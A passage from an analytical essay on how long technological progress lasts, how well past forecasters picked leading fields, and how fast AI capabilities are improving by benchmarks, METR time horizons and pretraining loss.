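The patent researchers disagree with Gordon about invention, but not about productivity. Gold (2019), in *Kellogg's Papanikolaou*, reports that they consider the latest wave comparable to the earlier ones, and their chart shows more breakthroughs per person around 2000 than at either previous peak. The wave also included methods for recombining and copying DNA, which are not usually considered information technology.

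A patent is considered disruptive if later inventors cite it without also citing the earlier work behind it. Park and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that patents had become much less disruptive over time. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) attributes 88% of the reported decline between 1980 and 2010 to a flaw in the data, which left out all citations to patents from before 1976. As a result, patents from around 1980 seemed to have few predecessors and looked more disruptive than they were. The paper finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980.

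*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) matched patents to census records covering all American companies with employees. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017, as did breakthroughs by Kelly and colleagues' measure. The link between a company's patents and its productivity did not weaken. But the growth left over after accounting for patents declined, for reasons the study does not establish.

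These replies weaken the claim that invention dried up much more than the claim that it narrowed. Fort and colleagues found that manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% by the 2010s, while the share from companies in information, management and professional services reached 66%. This is roughly what Thiel's contrast between bits and atoms would predict. Some of the shift may reflect how companies are classified, since a company that closes its factories but keeps designing the same products can stop being counted as a manufacturer.

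Patents are also an imperfect guide to growth. Issues in Science and Technology's *Beyond Patents* reports that American patent awards rose almost sixfold between 1984 and 2015 without any matching rise in productivity growth. The breakthrough index does better than a plain count, because its peak around 2000 falls within Gordon's one good decade of growth. But the index was low from 1935 to 1985, a period that includes much of the fastest productivity growth on record. The economic historian Alexander Field argues that inventions of the 1930s laid the groundwork for the post-war boom. If so, growth can lag invention by several decades.

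If the stagnation thesis is right, computing may have led for fifty years partly because progress in energy, transport and manufacturing had slowed. If so, computing's record is a poor guide to how long AI would stay ahead of fields that were advancing quickly.

### How long performance keeps improving

Performance records give a more direct measure of how long rapid progress lasts. The research group AI Impacts examined eleven of them, including the efficiency of tractors, the height of buildings, the span of bridges and the energy of particle accelerators. It counted 23 periods of progress, which lasted 5 to 78 years and averaged 20, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 5 to 53 years and averaged 21. These technologies were therefore improving about 55% of the time.

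The researchers picked the turning points from the graphs by eye and did no statistical analysis. Someone else could easily choose different points, and two of the records show how much difference that makes.

#### The brightest light

Between 424 BC and 1943, the intensity of the brightest artificial light rose by perhaps 0.4% a year, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity*. Lasers, which arrived in 1960, then raised it ten-billion-fold in 16 years, doubling it about every six months. Physicists already knew the necessary theory by 1930, and Charles Townes, one of the laser's inventors, thought it could have come that early, but hardly anyone had been looking for a brighter light.

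Progress then stalled because the pulses had become so intense that further amplification damaged the amplifier, according to the Nobel Committee for Physics' *Groundbreaking inventions in laser physics* (2018). A wider beam spread out the energy, but it required enormous lasers that only national institutes could afford, and some of these lasers could fire only a few shots a day.

In 1985 Donna Strickland and Gérard Mourou found a way round this, inspired by radar. They stretched a short laser pulse to about 300 trillionths of a second, amplified it, and compressed it to 2 trillionths. Because the stretched pulse lasted 150 times longer, the amplifier had to withstand only about 1/150 of the final peak power. Rapid progress resumed, and by 1999 a laser at Livermore in California had reached a petawatt (a million billion watts).

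AI Impacts dates the plateau from 1976 to 1995, while the Nobel Committee for Physics dates it from about 1970 to 1985. Both agree that the technology stalled, but their dates overlap by only nine years.

#### Power stations

American fossil-fuel power stations converted about 4% of their fuel's energy into electricity in 1900 and 39% in 2023, according to Visualizing Energy's *Power plant efficiency since 1900*. Efficiency grew by an average of 1.9% a year, but most of the improvement in steam plants came in the first two-thirds of the 20th century. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) finds that the average efficiency of coal plants stopped rising in the 1960s.

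Physics sets a ceiling on any engine that runs on heat:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

with both temperatures in kelvin. Steam at 540 °C (813 K) and cooling water at 30 °C (303 K) give a maximum of 63%, and unavoidable losses keep real plants well below that. Hotter steam would raise the ceiling but needs more expensive alloys. Engineers eventually got round the problem by burning gas in a turbine at around 1,500 °C, which lifts the theoretical maximum to 83%, and using the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine. The best of these combined-cycle plants exceed 60%.

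The survey's data for power stations end in 1970, so the plateau that began in 1960 appears only ten years long, though for coal it lasted decades. Other series also end mid-plateau, so the true average is longer than 21 years.

#### Why progress stops and restarts

AI Impacts lists several possible explanations for plateaus but doesn't estimate how often each one applies. A technology may reach a physical limit or the largest useful scale. Cheap fuel can remove the incentive to save it, regulation can hinder progress, and researchers can move to other work, as many did during the Second World War.

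Devendra Sahal's 1981 book *Patterns of Technological Innovation* offers the most interesting explanation. Sahal argued that engineers work for long periods within one basic design, a "technological guidepost", making many small improvements while keeping its essential features. Progress stops when they have built the best possible version, and it restarts when someone introduces a new basic design. Combined-cycle plants fit this pattern well, while Strickland and Mourou's method fits more loosely because they kept the laser and changed what happened to the pulse inside it.

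Sahal's idea explains why the envelope curve of a field can outlast every technology in it. It is much less useful for forecasting, because people generally recognise that a design was exhausted only after a better one has arrived, and the theory gives no way to estimate how long that will take.

### What the records suggest for AI

The current burst in AI is often said to have started in 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network trained on graphics processors, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. By that count, the burst is 14 years old in 2026 and would end in 2032 if it lasted the survey's average of 20 years.

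This calculation is too pessimistic, because that average includes bursts that ended before their fourteenth year, and AI's burst has already lasted longer than those. If a burst instead has a 5% chance of ending in any given year, which also gives an average length of 20 years, AI's burst has about a one in four chance of ending by 2032 and an even chance of lasting beyond 2040. As a rougher comparison, AI's burst has already lasted longer than the patent wave of the 1870s and nearly as long as the one in the 1920s and 1930s.

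These figures are a weak starting point for someone who knows nothing else about AI. AI Impacts drew its series from Sahal's book and its own study of sudden technological jumps, not from a random sample, and none of the series measures computing power. That omission matters less than the wide spread in the figures, from 5 to 78 years, because adding one uninterrupted 55-year run for transistor counts would raise the average only to 21.5 years.

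A larger problem is that the survey follows single measures, but AI has many. On ImageNet, the image collection behind the 2012 contest, the best accuracy rose from about 63% that year to about 90% in 2021 and has barely moved since. By that measure AI's burst ended after nine years, but by METR's time horizons it is still going. The estimate also depends on the starting date. Counting from 2017, when the transformer was introduced, instead of 2012 moves the simple 20-year estimate from 2032 to 2037.

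### A new field or a late stage of computing?

The answer depends most on how broadly the field is defined. The economist Carlota Perez argues that AI belongs to the computing revolution that began with the microprocessor in the 1970s. *What Is AI's Place in History?* (Perez, 2024) defines a technological revolution as a cluster of closely connected technologies, usually with a cheap material or energy source and a new infrastructure. AI depends on the internet, which depends on microprocessors, so Perez classes it as a possible "third leap" within computing. Its closest parallel would be plastics, which transformed many industries in the 1930s as part of the age of oil and mass production.

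On this view the burst began around 1971 and is 55 years old. That is fairly ordinary by the dates in Perez's article, where previous revolutions began 40 to 60 years apart, though Perez says in the same article that this one has lasted much longer than they did. It is unusually long by the standards of the AI Impacts survey, because if bursts had a 5% chance of ending each year, only about 6% would last 55 years.

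A longer history could count for or against AI. If technologies use up a fixed stock of possible improvements, a 55-year-old burst should be nearer its end than a 14-year-old one. But if some fields are better than others at finding new basic designs, computing's age is evidence that it is one of them and that AI has inherited good prospects. The survey includes too few long bursts to determine which explanation is right.

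In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) argues the opposite, that AI may be a general-purpose technology in its own right, comparable to steam, electricity and computing. Perez's argument from dependence also has a problem. Perez puts electricity inside the age of steel because generators and cables needed cheap steel, but by the same reasoning, computing belongs to the age of electricity. Kelly and colleagues classified patents by industry and found that electricity and chemicals were leading sources of breakthroughs, whereas Perez treats electricity and plastics as parts of something larger.

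Perez also suggests that the next revolution could combine AI with biotechnology and new materials. AI would then have started as a late stage of one revolution and become a founding part of the next, so it would have no single starting date.

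## Did past forecasters foresee which field would lead next?

For decades, people have made forecasts like Perez's suggestion about the next technological revolution, and some of the old ones are precise enough to check.

### The curve that predicted Sputnik

According to *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961), by the American rocket engineer G. Harry Stine, members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew a graph of travel speed in 1953 to convince people that spaceflight was coming. Stine's version runs from a horse at 30 mph in about 2000 BC, through a train at 128 mph in 1905, to aircraft at Mach 2 in the early 1950s. They extended the line and predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital speed, about 17,000 mph, in late 1957, and escape velocity, the speed needed to leave Earth altogether, soon afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik into orbit in October 1957,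 and its Luna 1 probe reached escape velocity in January 1959.

Most experts were far more cautious, even after Sputnik. According to the editor's introduction to Stine's essay, the director of the Fels Planetarium predicted a crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon in about 2000. At the start of 1958, *Look* magazine pooled scientists' opinions and predicted the first crewed satellite between 1970 and 1980. Stine guessed 1967, but Yuri Gagarin reached orbit in 1961.

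The Air Force's success should be discounted somewhat, because Stine told the story after the event and probably would not have told it if the curve had been wrong. Also, the earlier vehicles on the graph all carried people, but Sputnik did not. Since 1942, when Germany's V-2 reached about 3,000 mph, uncrewed rockets had been faster than any aircraft, so someone had to choose when to include them in the curve.

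Extending a constant growth rate would not have given 1957 either. At the 7.8% a year that aeroplanes had averaged since 1903, the crewed speed record would have reached orbital speed in about 1987. The officers must either have assumed that growth would accelerate or have drawn on what they knew about rockets. They had good reason to know a lot about them, because the Air Force had been working on an intercontinental missile, Atlas, since 1951, and such a missile must reach about nine-tenths of orbital speed.

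### Why the same curve failed

Stine extended the curve further and concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds" by 1982. In 1982, the record was still the one Apollo 10 had set in 1969.

On graph paper with a logarithmic vertical scale, steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Stine's curve bent upwards even on this paper, which meant that the growth rate was itself rising. The simplest formula that behaves this way is

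v(t) = A / (T − t)

where v is speed, A is a constant and T is a fixed date in the future. Speed doubles whenever the time remaining until T halves. If T is 1982, speed doubles between 1953 and mid-1967, doubles again by late 1974 and again by mid-1978, with the gaps always shrinking. Infinitely many doublings fit in before 1982, so the curve turns vertical there. Any formula of this type has such a date, whatever it describes.

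Stine had noticed that the speed of each kind of vehicle levelled off at a practical limit, and that speeds rose further only when a new kind appeared. The graph was therefore an envelope curve, and it bent upwards because new kinds of vehicle had been arriving at shorter intervals. Trains came thousands of years after people first rode horses, aeroplanes about 70 years after trains, and large rockets about 40 years after aeroplanes. To stay on the curve until 1982, engineers would have needed to produce a series of new kinds of vehicle at ever shorter intervals.

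In 1953 the successor to the aeroplane already existed. Engineers had been flying large rockets for a decade, they knew that bigger ones could reach orbit, and armed forces were willing to pay for them. In 1961 nobody had a successor to the rocket that could approach the speeds Stine expected, and relativity rules out anything faster than light. Stine admitted having no idea how those speeds would be reached, but thought a major breakthrough must be near because something had to happen "to keep the speed curve rising." This reverses cause and effect, because earlier breakthroughs had made the curve rise, and its rise did not guarantee another breakthrough.

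In a mailing-list post titled *STINE*, Broderick (1997), who writes about the technological future, blames the failure on joining four or five separate histories into one line. That can't be the whole explanation, since the forecast for 1957 joined the same histories and came true.

Stine believed that every trend curve would turn vertical before 2000. He predicted that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the sun produces, and that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. For people to live forever, life expectancy has to rise by at least a year every year. In the United States, it has risen by about a seventh of a year per year since 1961.

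Stine did best on computers, predicting in 1961 that they would match the brain's "four billion neural circuits" by 1970. Sullivan (1996) calls that figure guesswork in *PREDICTION*, a review of these forecasts, and neuroscientists now put the number of neurons at about 86 billion. But Sullivan credits Stine with foreseeing exponential growth in computing power. The largest supercomputers had more than four billion bits of memory by the mid-1980s, and a single chip had four billion transistors by about 2012, so the forecast was 15 to 40 years early. Computing, which would lead for the next half-century, ranked fifth of the six items on Stine's list, below eternal life and the energy of a star.

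### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade the list.

The judges worked independently and scored each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", short for "What were they thinking?"). A score of 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and 3 meant one that might still come true. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

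| Best-rated forecasts | Worst-rated forecasts |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, both worldwide and local | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and power |
| Satellite broadcasts direct to homes | Cheap and fairly effective ground-based missile defence |
| Many different uses for lasers | Human hibernation for hours or days |

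Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields: computers and communication, infrastructure and transportation, aerospace, materials, defence, health, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with no more than 50% in any other field.

Many of the failed forecasts were about transport. The economist John Kay noted that an article version of the list included personal flying platforms, super helicopters, giant supersonic jets, travel between planets, and cars powered by batteries or fuel cells. The forecast about cars was wrong in 2000, when almost all cars burned petrol or diesel, but more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide are now plug-in models. Engineers did build a supersonic airliner, but hardly any airlines wanted it. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser,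 finds this pattern in many old forecasts, with futurists fairly good at judging what would be technically feasible, but too optimistic about when it would arrive and poor at foreseeing its consequences.

In electronics, Kahn and Wiener correctly expected fax machines, instant credit checks, pagers and perhaps pocket phones. According to Kay, their main mistake was to expect too little. They pictured people at terminals connected to a huge central computer and did not foresee chips so small and cheap that everyone could own a computer.

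Muehlhauser (2016) re-examined Albright's results in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He accepts the grading but warns that it is hard to tell how good 45% is, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts to judge the same 100 innovations for comparison. Some forecasts, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", are too vague to grade reliably. Kahn and Wiener also said in the book that they were not trying to predict the future, although it contains hundreds of statements that look like predictions.

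Muehlhauser is more confident that the two men were overconfident. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation and that they would probably agree in 90% to 95% of cases. If they meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would happen, they were wrong about half of those. They may have meant only that 90 to 95 had a good chance, say 65% to 90%, but even that implies 58 to 86 successes. Muehlhauser favours the harsher interpretation because the book has a second list of "less likely" innovations, whose odds work out at 17% to 83%, and the innovations on the main list must have seemed more likely than those.

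Different graders get similar results. Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, graded the 100 forecasts alone and found that 49% had clearly come true by 2000 and another 25% were close. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned, Mullins (2018) could check 32 forecasts from the book and found 12 correct. The computing result matters more here than the total, but it does not show that Kahn and Wiener knew computing would lead, because they rated pocket phones and human hibernation as very likely in the same list.

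### Futurists and insiders

In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu published a harsher assessment, which graded individual forecasters instead of a single list. To avoid picking people who were already famous for being right or wrong, Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Luu took each prediction literally, so a near miss counted as a miss, and left out statements that something "may" happen. Only three futurists had made enough checkable predictions to receive a percentage. Ray Kurzweil, who had claimed 86%, scored 7%, while Patrick Dixon scored 10% and Michio Kaku 3%.

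One of the most common faults Luu found was great certainty that exponential growth would continue. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler invited readers to extrapolate the rise in travel speed from 100 mph in the 1880s to 18,000 mph in orbit, and explained the acceleration by saying that "technology feeds on itself." Luu thought Toffler very often chose trends that were about to stop. Kurzweil repeated Stine's mistake about lifespans when he predicted in 2001 that, within ten years, life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year.

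People who knew a subject in depth did better. The software engineer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, mostly for the following five to ten years. Microsoft's executives foresaw in the 1990s that the web browser could become a more important platform than Windows. Luu, who joined Google in 2013, also says that quite a few people there independently wanted the company to bet heavily on neural networks in 2012. This is the closest these records come to someone naming the next leading field in advance, but it's a recollection, and AI's burst had already begun by then. Luu also says that a competitor with the same information failed for years to see the importance of neural networks.

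Luu's percentages have several weaknesses. Luu was the only grader, read about half of Kaku's book, and chose the more accurate forecasters from memory. Those forecasters also mostly looked less far ahead. More importantly, grading predictions literally doesn't measure whether someone picked the right field. Luu correctly marked Kurzweil wrong for predicting that phones would translate conversations by the early 2000s, but phones do that now. Kurzweil missed most of the dates, but he spent decades saying that computing and AI would matter more than anything else, which looks like a good prediction in 2026.

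Holden Karnofsky, then joint head of Open Philanthropy, judged futurists more favorably in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022). He reports that the consultancy Arb Research graded predictions that three science fiction writers had made in their non-fiction about events at least 30 years ahead. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got about half right, and Robert Heinlein about 35%. Luu objects that these figures leave out near misses and give credit for vague remarks. Some of the gap between 7% and 50% must therefore come from the grading rules.

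Karnofsky argues that recent forecasts of advanced AI deserve more trust than Asimov's, because researchers have spent thousands of hours weighing evidence and stating probabilities. Luu replies that careful modelling adds little if the answer depends on one guessed number, such as the future price of computing. Luu seems right about such models, but the objection applies less to forecasts that do not depend on a single guess.

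### Do forecasters over-extend the leading field?

These cases suggest that failed forecasts come from assuming the leading field of the time will keep advancing. Stine and Toffler assumed this about travel speeds. Kurzweil did the same with computer chips around 2000, predicting that their growth would accelerate when engineers already expected it to slow.

Kahn and Wiener's list fits this explanation less well. No field outside computing scored above 50%, and the worst forecasts concerned hibernation and nuclear explosives, so their errors went far beyond transport. Transport also probably wasn't the fastest-moving field in 1967. Sullivan points out that Gordon Moore originally said the number of components on a chip doubled every year, or grew 100% a year. The crewed speed record was rising by about 20% a year at the time. Computing already led by the speed test, and according to Kay it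 was the only area where projecting past progress would have given too low a forecast.

Forecasters in the 1960s therefore seem to have expected too much from the field that impressed people most and underestimated the one improving fastest. In 1967, anyone who ignored the Moon race and compared rates of improvement could have picked the field that would lead next.

Someone who names AI in 2026 could be choosing it because it is famous or because it is improving fast. Its measured improvement is better evidence than its fame, which should count for nothing. Stine's two forecasts suggest also checking whether the next technology already exists. A forecast that AI will improve as developers apply known methods with more training compute resembles his forecast for 1957, while a forecast that progress will become almost unlimited by a certain year resembles his forecast for 1982. People who expect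 AI to speed up its own development need evidence of how that would work as well as a rising curve.

### Do forecasts do well where a trend is steady?

Albright asked whether Moore's law had made computing more predictable than other fields. Rapid, steady growth would certainly have made mistakes in computing forecasts less serious. Suppose a forecaster thinks an innovation needs a certain amount of computing power, and it turns out to need ten times as much. If computing power doubles every two years, the innovation arrives less than seven years late. In a field that improves by 1.9% a year, the same tenfold error would put the forecast off by 122 years.

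Kahn and Wiener looked 33 years ahead. Over that time, doubling every two years multiplies performance by more than 90,000, while growth of 5% a year multiplies it by five. With the faster growth, they could badly misjudge what a pocket phone would require and still be right by 2000, but with the slower growth, a similar misjudgement about aircraft made their forecast wrong.

Wider surveys also find that trends help. Mullins checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, counting each as correct if the event happened within 30% of the predicted time. Forecasts based on quantitative trends were right 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on expert opinion. But half of the successful trend forecasts came from one NASA study, and nearly all the expert ones came from a 1964 RAND Corporation report, so the gap may reflect those two documents more than the methods. An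 earlier study by Mullins's company, described by Fye (2013), found that forecasts about computers and robotics were more accurate than those about other technologies, but the reason could not be determined from its data.

Another possible explanation is that the computing forecasts were easier. Large companies already used computers for payrolls and accounts in 1967, so "pervasive business use of computers" was a safe prediction. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the 80% was due to Moore's law and how much to easy forecasts.

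A forecaster who follows a steady trend can also predict the wrong product. In 1998, Dixon correctly predicted that phone lines would become cheaper and concluded that homes would have a great many by 2005, but people bought mobile phones instead.

This means that broad predictions about what AI will be able to do by 2050 could prove accurate even if the forecasters badly misjudge how hard each task is, provided that AI keeps improving quickly. It gives much less support to the prediction that AI will stay the leading field. Travel speed was also on a rising trend when Stine wrote, and Moore's law looks like a safe basis for forecasts made in 1967 only because it continued for decades afterwards. Predicting that AI will keep the lead means predicting that its trend will last, and the success of forecasts about other trends that lasted is no evidence that this one will.

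## Is AI now improving faster than other technologies?

In 1967, a forecaster could have singled out computing by comparing how fast different technologies were improving. We can start the same comparison for AI with the patent estimates by Singh and colleagues, which cover far more technologies than other comparisons do. Those patents are too old to cover today's models, so we also need to look at AI's own record of improvement.

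### Estimating speed from patents

Researchers have long performance records for only about 30 technologies, which account for less than 15% of American patents. Singh and colleagues estimated how fast the rest are improving from how patents cite each other. MIT engineers developing this approach had covered 28 technologies by 2015, including solar panels and genome sequencing, according to MIT News.

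Citations link patents into chains from old inventions to new ones. A patent is central if many of these chains pass through it, which happens when an invention borrows from several fields and later inventions borrow from it. Some kinds of patent collect more citations than others for reasons unrelated to their importance. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the citations 1,000 times, preserving the number of citations each patent made and received, the ages of those citations, and the share that stayed within one technology class. They then compared each patent's real centrality with its centrality in the shuffled networks, and ranked the result from 0 to 1 among patents granted in the same year.

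The estimated rate for a domain is

K = e^(6.217X − 4.974)

where X is the average rank of the domain's patents, three years after grant. (The full formula also includes a correction for working in logarithms.) A domain of typical patents, with X at 0.5, gets about 15% a year, while one with X at 0.9 gets about 186%. The two constants come from fitting the formula to the 30 technologies with measured records. In earlier work on the same technologies, a closely related version of X explained roughly two-thirds of the variation in the logarithm of the rate. Individual estimates can therefore be well off.

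Most technologies improve slowly. The average rate is 19% a year, and 83% of domains improve by less than 25% a year. Only 201 of the 1,757 domains improve faster than 36.5% a year, the figure Singh and colleagues use for computer chips. Software is essential to nearly all the fastest domains, and the top twenty include software for controlling car engines. Singh and colleagues suggest that software improves quickly because programmers can usually change one part of a program without redesigning the others, whereas the parts of a machine interact. The number of patents in a domain explains only about 2% of the variation in speed.

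None of the domains the paper names is AI as such. The nearest covers image analysis and digital watermarking, and improves by 42% a year. The patent data also end in mid-2015, two years before the transformer was introduced. When applied to AI patents granted up to 2020, the same method ranks AI second only to optical telecommunications among about thirty technologies. But there is good reason not to rely on patents to measure AI's progress, because the method rates deep learning, the basis of every leading model, below the average AI technique and well below a rule-based approach that plays little part in those models.

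### AI's measured record

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The research group Epoch AI finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores, so it can compare old and new models that never took the same tests. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. An earlier version of the scale gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7.

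Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speed-up starting in April 2024. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026. That 20-point gain in a year is as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and more than the 14 points a year that Epoch had reported for the period since September 2024.

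METR's time horizon has a more intuitive unit. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, an improvement of roughly 590% a year. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026) reported in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that its successor, released two and a half months after it, had reached about 12 hours.

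Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to do the tasks. Plausible errors could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts lengthened them by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect the growth rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, because their times would understate the difficulty of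 those tasks. This possible bias has not been tested.

Nguyen and Fithian object that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. The best models passed through this range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so some of the rapid growth in their time horizons in those years was probably easy to achieve. Outside this range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need, so the objection is weaker for recent models, whose time horizons are hours long.

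METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results measure AI's judgment at one point in time, so they can't be used to estimate how fast it is improving, but they show that METR's trend covers only part of what people mean by ability.

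Some AI benchmarks are now saturated, meaning that they can no longer distinguish between the best models. One is Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

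AI has also become much cheaper for a given level of ability. Epoch estimated in 2025 that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions had fallen 40-fold a year. For other ability levels and subjects, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. These figures may somewhat overstate progress, since developers can tune a small, cheap model to score well on a popular test, and companies sometimes cut prices to win customers.

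### Has the rate itself gone up?

AI can pass the speed test without accelerating, since a field that improves at a steady rate can still be the fastest. But if AI is accelerating, rates averaged over several years understate how fast it is improving now.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: Epoch's own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a fixed date, the same kind of curve that misled Stine about travel speeds.

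A flexible curve can fit old data closely and still forecast badly. Epoch therefore fitted each curve to only the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also dropped observations to see whether the best-performing curve changed.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines fit them best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores jumped when reasoning models arrived and then rose two to three times as fast as before. But several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the study could not establish a precise growth rate.

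WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training for. Its data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could have missed a change. The other three measures depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. Epoch warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

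Anthropic has its own version of Epoch's capabilities index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data, estimated that scores on this version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Outsiders can't check much of this assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The two indexes also differ on recent progress, and Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's contains more coding, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end.

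The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that AI's accelerations in 2024 and 2025 happened at different companies. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On this reading, the field as a whole is moving about twice as fast as in 2023, not four times as fast, although the data for Anthropic are still sparse.

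### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts text, so it does not depend on anyone's choice of exam questions. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. If it gave probability p to the piece that actually comes next, the loss on that piece is −ln p. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large sample of text, and perplexity is e raised to the power of that average. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among three equally likely options.

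In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to these losses. On the fitted lines, loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, more than in the previous four years together.

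In those earlier years, capability improved in ways that loss didn't measure. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), yet benchmark scores rose sharply in that period. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning, which the base model's loss can't reflect. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and presents Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time.

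The sevenfold figure may also be less dramatic than it sounds. Mowshowitz reports a worry that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models divide text into pieces, which affects the average loss per piece. The sample of code was also small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the data but argues that OpenAI spent about two years failing to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the early line is unusually flat and the later one unusually steep. Averaged over the whole period, loss fell by 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about double the early rate. This seems a fairer estimate of OpenAI's long-run progress in pretraining, though it would become too low if the steep decline lasted another year or two.

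### AI beside solar power, batteries, sequencing and launch

Progress in other technologies is measured in more familiar units. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the cost of electricity from new large solar plants at 46 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 4.4 cents in 2023, adjusted for inflation. The price of solar panels alone fell from about $106 per watt in 1976 to 38 cents in 2019, or 12% a year. BloombergNEF, an energy research company, found that lithium-ion battery packs cost about $800 per kilowatt-hour in 2013 and $115 in 2024. The price fell only about 8% the following year.

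The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome from 2001 to 2022. The cost fell from about $7.1 million in October 2007 to $7,700 four years later, as laboratories adopted machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. Progress then slowed, and the cost fell from about $1,250 in late 2015 to $525 in 2022. Some companies have since advertised genomes for $100 or less, but that price covers only the materials.

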